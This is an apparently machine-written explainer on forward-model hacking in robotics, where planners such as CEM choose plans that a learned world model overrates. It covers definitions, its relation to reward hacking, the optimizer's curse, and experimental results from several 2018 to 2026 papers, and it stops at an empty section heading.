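# Forward-model hacking: plans that succeed in a learned world model and fail in reality

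## Planning with a learned forward model

Forward-model hacking occurs when a planner searches for actions using a learned model of the world and chooses a plan that succeeds in the model but fails in reality. For example, a robot carries out the plan, and a box tips or a part jams. Most of the technical literature calls this failure model exploitation. It can only happen in systems that choose actions by predicting their results.

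### States, actions and the forward model

The state of the world at any moment includes where the robot's arm and the box are and how fast each is moving. When the robot takes an action, such as moving its gripper slightly, the world changes to a new state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) writes the true rule for this change as P*(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. A robot rarely has access to the state itself. It has a camera image, which shows only part of the state and leaves out, for example, the weight of the box.

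A forward model is a learned function that takes the current state and a proposed action and predicts what happens next. It stands in for P*, which nobody can write down for a real kitchen or factory. Researchers now mostly say "world model", and they use the term loosely. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the study of motor control, which already used the term "forward model", to today's video generators and learned simulators. It also distinguishes world models from inverse models, policies and reward models. An inverse model takes a desired state and predicts the action that would bring it about. A policy maps camera images to actions and need not predict anything. A reward model scores a situation but doesn't model how the world changes.

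Much of the evidence on planning with these models comes from a few simulated tasks:

- Wall: an agent starts in one of two rooms and has to reach a point in the other by going through a door.
- TwoRoom: much the same problem from a different benchmark, with a red dot as the agent.
- PushT: a pusher has to shove a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation.
- Cube: a robot arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a target.
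- Metaworld: a suite of tabletop jobs for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

### Training on recorded transitions

The model that Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built and released in *DINO-WM* is a good running example because later studies of planning failures keep returning to it. It was trained on recordings that alternate between images and the actions taken, with no rewards or task labels. For the Wall environment, the team generated 1,920 trajectories of random movement, each 50 steps long.

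Every image first passes through an encoder. Here the encoder is DINOv2, an image network that had already learned general visual features and that the team left unchanged. It divides the picture into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the features of the most recent frames together with the actions and outputs features for the next frame. Training adjusts the predictor to shrink one quantity:

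loss = ‖ predictor(z_t, a_t) − encoder(o_{t+1}) ‖²

Here o is an image, z is its features and a is an action. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted features and the features of the actual next frame. A latent world model is a forward model that predicts in an encoder's feature space instead of in pixels or physical coordinates. One step of the model usually covers a block of five actions, because neighbouring frames look almost alike.

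Other latent world models plan the same way but use different components. *LeWorldModel* (LeWM; Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together and encodes each image as a single vector instead of a grid of patches. This makes planning up to 48 times faster than with models built on a large pretrained encoder.

Planning success depends heavily on the amount of training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 200 PushT trajectories, the planner reached its goal 8% of the time; with 18,500 trajectories, it reached the goal 92% of the time. The kind of data matters too, because the loss covers only recorded transitions and robot recordings contain few failures, while a planner can propose any action, including ones unlike anything in the recordings.

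Another mismatch is that DINO-WM predicts from real frames in training but has to run several steps ahead on its own output in planning, so an error in step one becomes part of the input to step two. One partial remedy is to train on longer runs of the model's own predictions. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, tried runs of up to six steps. Two steps worked best in simulated navigation and six in manipulation with real robot data.

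### A goal image and a cost

A plan is a sequence of actions. To choose among plans, a planner assigns each one a cost, a number that is lower for better plans.

DINO-WM and its relatives take the goal as a picture. The user supplies an image of the world as it should end up, with the block in place or the agent in the other room, and the encoder turns it into features z_g. The forward model then predicts the features ẑ_T that a candidate plan would lead to after its last step, T. The cost is the squared distance between the two:

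cost = ‖ ẑ_T − z_g ‖²

The horizon is the number of steps the planner predicts ahead, which in the standard setting is five model steps, or 25 actions. This cost function depends only on the end of the predicted path, so a plan that knocks the block around but leaves it in the right place scores as well as one that moves it there directly. It also doesn't test whether the predicted path is physically possible. Terver and colleagues acknowledge that their search has no theoretical guarantee that the plan is feasible, and they call it "planning" mainly because that is the usual term.

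Goal images are convenient because a new task needs only a new picture. They also allow clean tests, which usually take the start and goal from the same recorded trajectory, often 25 steps apart. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the goal is then reachable by construction, so any failure must come from the planner or the model.

### One search, step by step

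The standard planner for these models is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It needs no calculus and no knowledge of the model's insides, only the ability to score candidates. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, give the settings of the planner released with DINO-WM. One search goes like this:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, centred at first on zero.
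3. Run each sequence through the forward model to the horizon and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences. Move the centre of the distribution to their average and set its width to their spread.
5. Repeat from step 2 until 30 rounds are done, then return the centre of the final distribution as the plan.

If each action is a two-dimensional movement, described by two numbers, then a plan of 25 actions is a list of 50 numbers, and the planner searches a 50-dimensional space. The candidates are widely scattered in the early rounds, then gradually cluster in whatever region has given low costs so far. By the end, the planner has scored 9,000 sequences and run the forward model for 45,000 steps. The plan it returns is an average and may not match any sequence it scored.

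Planning with a learned model makes sense because the model makes predictions quickly. A simulator of ropes or loose grains can take several seconds for one step, whereas DINO-WM makes a batch of 32 one-step predictions in 0.014 seconds. Trying 9,000 plans on a physical robot is impractical.

CEM can converge on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, and it works less well as the number of action dimensions grows. Since the models are differentiable, one could instead improve a single plan by gradient descent, adjusting each action in the direction that lowers the cost. Gradient descent did much worse in tests by Zhou and colleagues. On PushT, its plans succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 86% for plans from CEM.

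Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is closely related to CEM. It also samples sequences around a current plan, but it replaces the hard cut with a weighted average in which a candidate's weight falls exponentially as its cost rises. The released versions differ in details such as whether the sampling width stays fixed and whether the planner returns the average or one of the samples.

### Replanning, and policies trained inside a model

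A robot can execute only the first part of a plan, take a new image, and run the search again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control, or replanning. Each new search starts from a real observation, so the prediction errors that had built up don't carry over.

Replanning can improve success rates substantially. Zhou and colleagues compared executing the full plan from a single CEM search with searching repeatedly on the same tasks. Repeated searches raised success from 74% to 96% on Wall, but only from 86% to 90% on PushT. The amount of replanning depends on the protocol. Maes and colleagues execute all 25 actions before searching again and allow 50 actions in total, so LeWM has two plans per attempt. A success rate measured this way can include attempts in which the first plan failed and the second succeeded. Replanning helps only if the task can still be completed after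 the first plan fails, which may not be possible if the robot has knocked a glass onto the floor.

One can also use a forward model to train a policy beforehand, instead of searching at run time. The policy acts, the model predicts the result, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards actions whose predicted results are good. Dreamer, a well-known family of reinforcement-learning systems, works like this. After training, the robot can run the policy without the model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that such a policy takes much less computation to run than a CEM search but often generalises poorly. A planner searches again at every decision and can take a new goal image without retraining.

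Both routes optimise against a model's predictions, so both can suffer from its errors. The damage is easier to study with a planner, because each search produces one plan that an experimenter can execute, then compare the outcome with the model's prediction.

### Systems that plan this way in 2026

Sampling plans and scoring them in feature space is now close to a default method. The platform paper *stable-worldmodel* counted at least five recent projects that had each written their own CEM planner, including DINO-WM, LeWM and V-JEPA 2, whose action-conditioned version plans for robot arms. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compares five families of world model on four tasks, using action sequences that CEM proposed. Success rates are often good. In *LeWAM* (2026), a newer latent world model reaches 84% on PushT and 86% on Cube with CEM, compared with 92% and 64% for LeWM.

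The other large group is robot video models, which predict future camera frames given the robot's actions, and a person can watch the result. According to Wang and colleagues, robotics groups use these models to filter candidate actions before the robot moves, search over possible futures, and test policies without a real environment. They warn that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies and still be unsafe to optimise a policy against. A search through thousands of candidates is more likely to find one that exploits the model's errors than a ranking of a few existing policies is.

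### Predicted cost and true cost

Every plan has a predicted cost and a true cost. The predicted cost is the planner's objective computed on the outcome the model predicts, ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖². To measure the true cost, an experimenter executes the plan, encodes the final frame from the robot or simulator, and computes its squared distance to z_g. Both costs use the same encoder, goal and formula, so any gap between them comes from the forward model's prediction.

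Even the true cost only approximates success, because it is a distance between image features. Benchmarks usually decide success from physical positions, for example whether the agent stopped within a set distance of the target.

Researchers have proposed various scores for detecting bad plans before executing them. These scores are commonly evaluated by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed plan scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For example, if two failed plans score 5 and 3 and two successful plans score 4 and 1, the failed plan scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score with no information has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for successful plans.

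During a search, the planner compares plans by predicted cost alone, because true costs exist only after execution. Suppose plan A has a predicted cost of 3 and a true cost of 3, while plan B has a predicted cost of 1 and a true cost of 20 because the model is wrong about what B's actions do. CEM ranks B above A, keeps B, and draws its next samples around plans like B. Tian and colleagues found that searches on released models sometimes end in plans like B.

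## What counts as forward-model hacking

On one of the Wall problems that Tian and colleagues studied, CEM had a working plan after 10 rounds of search. By round 30 it had switched to a different plan, which the model also predicted would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success and execution fails, and genuine if execution succeeds.

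Plans fail for many reasons, though, and the model isn't always at fault. So it helps to add a third condition to their two. A plan is hacked if:

1. the model predicts that the plan reaches the goal,
2. the plan fails when the robot executes it, and
3. the model's error explains both the good rating and the failure.

*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes model exploitation as the optimisation over actions finding states where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

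The true cost is the score that a perfect forward model would have given, so it shows whether the learned model's error is responsible. A hacked plan would lose its good rating under a perfect model. The error can come from any source. On Wall, for example, the failing plans count even though they exploit position labels in the released training data that disagree with the camera frames.

### A definition over pairs of policies

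*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines the problem by comparing policies, without mentioning success or failure. A fixed plan counts as a policy that chooses each action based only on the time step.

The value of a policy, J, is the total reward it earns on average, where a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Value depends on how the world responds to actions, so each policy has one value under the true transition rule T and another under the learned model T′. The two are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

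J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, π is strictly better in reality and π′ is strictly better in the model.

Adding labels and numbers to a two-state system from their paper shows how this works. The states are "upright" and "fallen". A walker earns 1 for every step it spends upright, and once it falls it can't get up. In reality, action A keeps it upright and action B knocks it over half the time. The model swaps the effects of A and B. With γ = 0.9, always choosing A is worth 10 in reality and always choosing B is worth about 1.8. These values are reversed in the model, so a planner that uses it will choose B.

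The definition concerns only how a model ranks policies. A model can get every value badly wrong and still be safe in this sense, as long as it never reverses a comparison. The definition also doesn't depend on how likely a search is to find a reversed pair. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already defined reward hacking this way in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They made no assumptions about the route an optimiser takes, because the results of deep reinforcement learning are so hard to predict. Under this definition, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable once the set of policies is rich enough. Exploitability is a property of the model, so a model can be exploitable even if a particular search doesn't produce a hacked plan.

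The two definitions do not always agree. A model that reverses the ranking of two nearly equal plans is exploitable, even if both plans work and the error doesn't matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues concede this and offer a looser version, in which the gap between the plans must exceed some tolerance ε both in the model and in reality. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a good definition of reward hacking needs a threshold on the true reward, so that only results below it count as hacking. For a hacked plan, that threshold is the line between success and failure.

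A plan can also be hacked without a reversed pair. Suppose bolts hold a box to the floor and the model predicts that a push will move it. The plan to push it is hacked, but every other plan fails as well, so no alternative does strictly better in reality.

But the definitions usually agree. Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan from earlier in the search with the failing plan that CEM returned on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In all 82, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so each search contained a reversed pair.

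### Failures with other causes

The most closely related failure is reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The score was a poor proxy for winning the race, but no prediction was wrong, since the boat really did collect the power-ups.

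Skalse and colleagues give a simpler example. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value these results at 1 and 2. The robot could predict the effect of every action perfectly and still choose the wrong rooms. (Leaving something out isn't always harmful: if the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.)

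For a planner, the predicted cost and the true cost help to tell these cases apart:

| Predicted cost | True cost | Task | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Fails | Hacked plan |
| Low | Low | Fails | Wrong objective (reward hacking) |
| High | High | Fails | Weak search, an impossible goal, or a model that underrates plans that would work |
| Low | Low | Succeeds | Working plan, even if parts of the prediction were wrong |

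In a search failure, the planner never tries a good plan that it would have ranked first. A perfect forward model wouldn't help, because the planner would still miss that plan. Distinguishing this from a scoring failure takes further tests, since a poor score alone doesn't show which plans the search skipped.

A plan that fails through bad luck can look just like a hacked one. If a plan works nine times in ten and the model predicts exactly that, the one failure in ten is not a model error. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separate noise in the world itself (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty about the model (epistemic uncertainty). An optimiser can exploit the model where data is scarce and epistemic uncertainty is large. In a noisy setting, one failed run proves little, so an experimenter has to repeat the plan and compare its actual success rate with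 the predicted one. The definition over pairs of policies already allows for this, since J is an average.

Some prediction errors don't change which policy is chosen. Bhamidipaty and colleagues build a model of a three-state system by mixing the true transition probabilities, weighted at 70%, with uniform noise. Every probability in the model is wrong. The better action, for example, keeps the system in the rewarding state with probability 0.59 in the model and 0.70 in reality. But the policies they compare differ only in how often they choose the better action. Choosing it more often is better in both the model and reality, so the model still ranks the policies correctly.

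Janner and colleagues saw something similar with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They replayed a 450-step hopping sequence in the learned model 1,000 times, and the predictions drifted until the regular hopping motion was hard to recognise. Even so, the trained policy's returns in the model correlated highly with its returns in the actual environment, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the actual return. They trained the policy only on short predicted sequences, so this is not evidence that long plans are safe.

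In forward-model hacking, the planner's own search produces the "adversarial plan", even when nobody is attacking the system. Someone could also attack a planning robot, for example by tampering with its camera, but that is a different problem.

### Why exploitation can be recast as reward hacking

Model exploitation and reward hacking can both result in a bad policy ranking above a good one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the first implies the second, in that any exploitable pair of transition models yields a hackable pair of reward functions, meaning two reward functions that rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

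The proof uses visit counts. F^π(s, a) is the average number of times that policy π takes action a in state s in the real world, with later visits discounted by γ as before. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, then adding everything up, gives J. Now take a pair where reality favours π and the model favours π′, and define a new reward:

R′ = F^π′ − F^π

R′ is positive for whatever π′ does more often than π and negative for whatever it does less often. Under R′, π′ scores higher than π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always positive here. Under the original reward, π still scores higher. The two rewards therefore rank the same two policies differently in the same real world, with no error in the dynamics.

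For the walker, always choosing A produces a count of 10 for A while upright. Always choosing B produces about 1.8 for B while upright and 8.2 for B while fallen. The new reward therefore equals these counts for B and is −10 for A while upright. It is highest when the walker is lying on the floor. No designer would specify such a reward by accident, and writing it down requires already knowing the reversed pair. The result helps mathematicians treat the two problems together, but it gives an engineer with a bad forward model no reason to look for the fault in the reward.

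The reverse does not hold, as the paper shows with a counterexample. One reward is 1 whenever the agent takes action a₁, and the other is 1 whenever it takes a₂. With γ = 0.9, the policy that always takes a₁ has value 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, while the policy that always takes a₂ has values 0 and 10. The rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But a wrong world model cannot produce this reversal. The rewards depend only on the action, and each policy takes the same action in every state, so a false prediction about the next state does not change either policy's value.

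### Borderline cases

A plan that works despite a wrong prediction doesn't count as forward-model hacking. For example, the model might predict that a block will slide straight to its target, when in reality the block spins on the way but still arrives. The model may still be exploitable, because the same mistake about spinning could make another plan fail.

Goal images are harder to classify. Suppose the image shows a mug on a shelf but doesn't indicate that the mug should still be full. A plan that spills the coffee and then puts the mug in the right place has a low predicted cost and a low true cost. This is reward hacking because the goal left out what mattered, as in the cleaning example. A better forward model wouldn't prevent it. Now suppose the camera can't show how heavy the mug is, the model predicts a clean lift, and the gripper drops it. The true cost is high, and if a drop was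 the likely result from the start, the plan counts as forward-model hacking.

One system can have both faults. Ibarz and colleagues used a learned video model to plan their robots' actions, and they write that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in both the model and the reward function, making performance inconsistent. The terms can also overlap. *AI Finds A Way* counts it as reward hacking when the reward is reasonable but the agent finds glitches in its training environment. If that environment is a learned model, its glitches are prediction errors and both names fit.

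### A policy trained inside the model

The best-known early example uses a policy instead of a planner. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained the policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game and then moved it to the real game. The game is a VizDoom scenario called Take Cover, in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

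Two networks learned from 10,000 recorded runs of random play. The first compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and the second predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The policy was a small controller with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary search adjusted to maximise survival inside the model.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing during some runs. When a fireball did start to form, certain movements made it vanish. Neither works in the real game. The controller also received the predicting network's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's internal memory.

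Their remedy was to make the model noisier. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one over 100 runs of the real game:

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
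| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit inside the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller scored better in reality than in training. At higher temperatures, the added noise made the model too difficult to learn from. The highest scores inside the model came with the worst real results, so finding the right temperature required runs of the real game.

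The lowest temperature is an odd case for the definitions. The monsters in the model never fire there, whatever the controller does, so almost any policy gets a perfect score. If all the scores were exactly equal, the model would not rank any policy above another, and the model and the game would not be an exploitable pair. But the trained controller meets all three conditions for hacking: the model predicts survival, the player dies in the real game, and the missing fireballs explain both. The fireballs that vanish when the controller moves in certain ways are a clearer case of exploitation, because the search had to find those movements.

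The model in this experiment also made a harmless error. It couldn't track how many monsters were in the room, but the policy trained at the better temperature still beat the game.

Robotics groups now face the same problem with video models. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a case where the model imagines a successful grasp but the real robot misses. They call such systematic mismatches hallucination, and warn that they give the policy "spurious success signals" to learn from. Training inside an imperfect model can still improve a policy. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, their starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time. An earlier method that treats the video model as an ordinary simulator raised this to 50.9%, with no gain on the longest tasks. Their method, which starts many imagined runs close to the critical moments and later retrains the model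 on the improved policy's behaviour, reached 69.5% with the same number of recorded trajectories.

Wang and colleagues recommend judging learned environments by whether they preserve the real-world ranking of policies, as well as by how good the video looks. This criterion is close to the definition over pairs of policies, though they arrive at it for engineering reasons.

### No intent involved

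Forward-model hacking requires no intent to deceive, although "hacking", "cheating" and "fooling the model" all sound deliberate. Ha and Schmidhuber write that their agent moved as if it had superpowers, but the evolutionary search only kept parameters that led to longer survival in the model, just as CEM only sorts candidates by predicted cost. Neither procedure can distinguish a plan that works from one that exploits an error. Much of reward hacking requires no such intent either, since the agent, according to *AI Finds A Way*, is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it.

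### Where the term comes from

This failure was documented before it had a name. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, Schneider (1996) tried to move a simulated cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points and computed the best policy as if the model were correct. The policy worked when the cart started 12 units from the target but crashed from further away, because the best path according to the model strayed far from the data. A cautious version that accounted for the model's uncertainty succeeded from 17 units away.

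Bhamidipaty and colleagues point to this paper as an early use of "exploit" in the modern sense. That seems generous, because in Schneider's title the engineer exploits the uncertainty estimates, and the crash has no special name.

The usual term at the time was "model bias". Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trace it to work from 1997 and 2011. They were also among the first to write that a learned policy "tends to exploit" regions where the model has too little data, and that predictions there can be wrong "to the policy's advantage", which is the core of the later concept. Ha and Schmidhuber's game experiment appeared the same year. In 2019 Janner and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks and described it as a problem that several recent papers had raised. A year later Ibarz and colleagues gave it a section heading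 and called it well known.

"Forward-model hacking" is not an established term, and other names are still in use. "Planner overfitting" refers to a planner that finds spurious shortcuts in a learned model. The "sim-to-real gap" covers controllers that work in a simulator and fail on hardware, whether or not the simulator was learned from data. "Hallucination" is common in work on robot video models. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that policies may exploit "world-model biases", combining "bias", a term from the 1990s, with "exploit", a verb from 2018.

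## Why a search selects the plans its model overrates

A forward model overrates some plans and underrates others. If a planner picked plans at random, these errors would often cancel out over many tasks. But a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted rating, and a plan can be rated highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Searching for high ratings therefore partly selects for plans the model overrates.

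### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares N candidate plans. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of plan i as

c_i = r_i + ε_i

where r_i is the true cost and ε_i is the model's error. A negative error makes the plan look better than it is.

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates, even if each plan's error averages zero. Suppose two plans both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal chance. The chosen plan's predicted cost is 12 only if both errors are +2, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 8. The average is therefore 9, although the true cost is always 10. With five such plans the average drops to about 8.1, because the planner has more chances to find an underestimate, even though the model is as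 accurate as before.

The general argument is short. Let w be the winner and b the plan with the lowest true cost. The winner has the lowest predicted cost, so c_w ≤ c_b. If the errors average zero and are independent of the true costs, the average of c_b is just r_b. And no plan has a lower true cost than b. Together,

average c_w ≤ r_b ≤ average r_w

On average, the model underestimates the cost of the plan that the search selects, and that plan's true cost is at least as high as that of the best plan available.

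Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who trusts value estimates and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for minimisation problems from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

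The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. For three equally good options, with estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54. If they are two units apart, it is 0.21, because the best option then has the highest estimate 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had given the last two shortfalls as 0.22 and 0.05.

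Safety limits inside the model have the same weakness. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that meeting a cost limit inside the model doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly. If a planner must keep the predicted collision risk below a limit, plans whose risk the model underestimates will pass more easily.

### How the bias grows with the number of candidates

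Rearranging c_w ≤ c_b gives r_w − r_b ≤ ε_b − ε_w. The winner can be worse than the best plan only by as much as their errors differ. For errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, Jia and colleagues turn this into a bound on the average loss:

average r_w − r_b ≤ 2σ√(2 ln N)

The worst-case limit is 6.8σ for 300 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000. The errors of different plans may depend on one another.

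Their second result concerns how much better the winner looks than it is. If all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian, then for large N

average r_w − c_w ≈ σ√(2 ln N)

The formula runs somewhat above the exact average, which one can compute directly:

| Candidates | σ√(2 ln N) | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5σ | 0.85σ |
| 30 | 2.6σ | 2.0σ |
| 300 | 3.4σ | 2.9σ |
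| 9,000 | 4.3σ | 3.8σ |

A CEM round has 300 candidates, and a full search has 9,000. This thirtyfold increase raises the bias by about a third, so on this account a larger search should do only a little more damage.

A small increase can still change which plan wins, because bad plans usually outnumber good ones. For example, one good plan with a true cost of 20 might compete with 299 bad plans that each have a true cost of 28. If σ is 1, the most underestimated bad plan has a predicted cost of about 25, and the good plan wins easily. If σ is 3, that predicted cost falls to about 19, and the good plan loses more often than it wins. If σ stays at 3 and only the number of bad plans grows, to about 9,000, the lowest predicted cost among them falls to about 16.5, and the good plan usually loses.

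### Which errors matter

An error that all candidates share has no effect on the choice. Adding 5 to every predicted cost leaves the ranking unchanged, so σ measures only the part of the error that differs between candidates. The shared part can be large. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) executed 128 candidates from CEM's final round in each of many situations and compared their predicted and true costs. Error shared by every candidate in a situation accounted for 35% to 83% of the variance in the cost error, depending on the model and task.

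So a model's overall prediction error can exaggerate the danger. But CEM's last rounds contain many nearly tied plans, so even a small error determines which one it selects.

The simple model also leaves out an asymmetry. Predicted cost is a squared distance, so it can't fall below zero. A plan that reaches the goal exactly has a true cost of zero, so any error in its predicted cost can only make it look worse, whereas an error can make a bad plan look much better.

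Jia and colleagues found this pattern on Metaworld, with DINO-WM as the model. They built short tasks from expert demonstrations, so each task had a known solution, and used other 30-step excerpts from demonstrations as alternative plans. They then subtracted each plan's predicted cost from its true cost. A positive difference means that the model overrated the plan.

| Plan | Median true cost minus predicted cost |
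|---|---|
| The known solution | −0.58 |
| The most similar excerpt from other demonstrations | −0.23 |
| The excerpt the model rates best out of 100 | −0.14 |
| The plan the model rates best in CEM's final round | +0.29 |

The model underrated plans chosen without it but overrated the plan that CEM found. CEM's best-rated plan failed on 68 of the 112 tasks, and in all 68 its true cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. Selection is one possible reason. Another is that CEM's plans lie further from the training data than the excerpts do, and the model's errors are larger there.

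A second analysis by the same team removes that complication by changing only the number of candidates. The team took 30 excerpts for each of 168 new tasks, executed all of them, and let the model choose from random subsets of different sizes.

| Excerpts to choose from | At least one works | Choice by true cost works | Choice by predicted cost works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 77% | 68% | 54% |
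| 30 | 95% | 80% | 50% |

With 30 excerpts there is nearly always a working plan, and the cost function picks one four times out of five when it scores the real outcomes. When it scores the model's predictions instead, it does hardly better than a random pick. Adding excerpts helped or hurt depending on how well the model ranked them. On the third of tasks where it ranked them best, going from one excerpt to 30 raised success from 47% to 63%, but on the third where it ranked them worst, success fell from 42% to 32%.

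### What resampling and gradients change

All of this assumes a list of candidates fixed in advance, without looking at the errors. CEM doesn't work that way, and Jia and colleagues say that none of their conditions hold for CEM as it runs in practice. They use the bounds to generate predictions to test.

Resampling can lead CEM towards plans that the model overrates. A neural network's output usually varies smoothly with its input, so similar plans tend to have similar errors. If an overrated plan is among the 30 that CEM keeps, many of the next 300 samples land near it and share some of its favourable error. The next round starts from there and can find a plan that the model overrates even more. Independent draws would each have to find such an error from scratch.

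Second, the candidates become more alike. In the early rounds they lead to very different places, and their true costs differ by a lot compared with the model's errors. Later they all end up in roughly the same place, so their true costs hardly differ and the errors determine the ranking. The disappointment Smith and Winkler describe is largest in this situation.

A planner that follows gradients has a more direct route to the errors. Each of its steps follows the downhill slope of the predicted cost, which is the sum of two slopes:

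−∇c = −∇r − ∇ε

The search improves the plan when it follows the slope of the true cost, but following the slope of the model's error only lowers the predicted cost. Near a plan that is already good, the true cost is almost flat, so the search mostly follows the slope of the error.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tracked the predicted and true costs during a search with DINO-WM on PointMaze, a simulated task of moving a ball through a maze. With gradient descent, the predicted cost fell but the true cost did not, so the gap kept growing. They suggest two reasons: small gradient steps can lead the search into states unlike the training data, and the predicted cost may be a rugged function of the actions, with many poor local minima. Their results favour the second. Retraining the model on the real outcomes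 of the planner's own plans did not close the gap, but training it to withstand small worst-case disturbances made the predicted cost smoother and narrowed the gap.

### More rounds, worse plans

Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round of a CEM search, each time from the same starting situation, to see what happens during the search. They used DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWM on 200 problems each from Cube and TwoRoom.

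| Task | Success at the best round | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 (round 11) | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The predicted cost kept falling on all three tasks, by a factor of 30 to 200 over the search. But on Wall, the median true cost fell until round 11 and then rose. Anyone watching only the predicted cost would have concluded the plans were still improving.

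The declines on Cube and TwoRoom are small, at 8 and 6 problems out of 200. But a success rate is a net figure, and it hides problems that the search solved and later lost while it was solving others. CEM had a working plan at some point for 152 of the Cube problems and ended with a failing plan on 25 of them. On TwoRoom it lost 12 of 165, and on Wall 64 of 122. (A later section uses this fraction to compare planners.)

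Tian and colleagues also tested the explanation directly on Wall. They executed 50 candidates from a given round and measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates appeared, on average, in their true costs. The share was 85% at round 10 and 44% at round 20. If the errors were independent of the true costs, the variance of the error would be about a fifth of the variance of the true cost at round 10 and about 1.3 times as large at round 20, so by round 20 the ranking would reflect the model's errors more than the quality of the plans.

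This result doesn't fully explain the decline. A share of 44% is still positive, so choosing candidates with lower predicted costs should improve the plans, though slowly. The average probably mixes problems where the search was still making progress with problems where a lower predicted cost accompanied a higher true cost.

Extreme actions may explain some of the failures, since CEM doesn't keep its samples inside the range of the training data. Clipping every action to that range raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61 and on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside the range before clipping. The failing plans there consist of ordinary actions whose combined result the model predicts incorrectly.

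### The labelling mistake behind the Wall result

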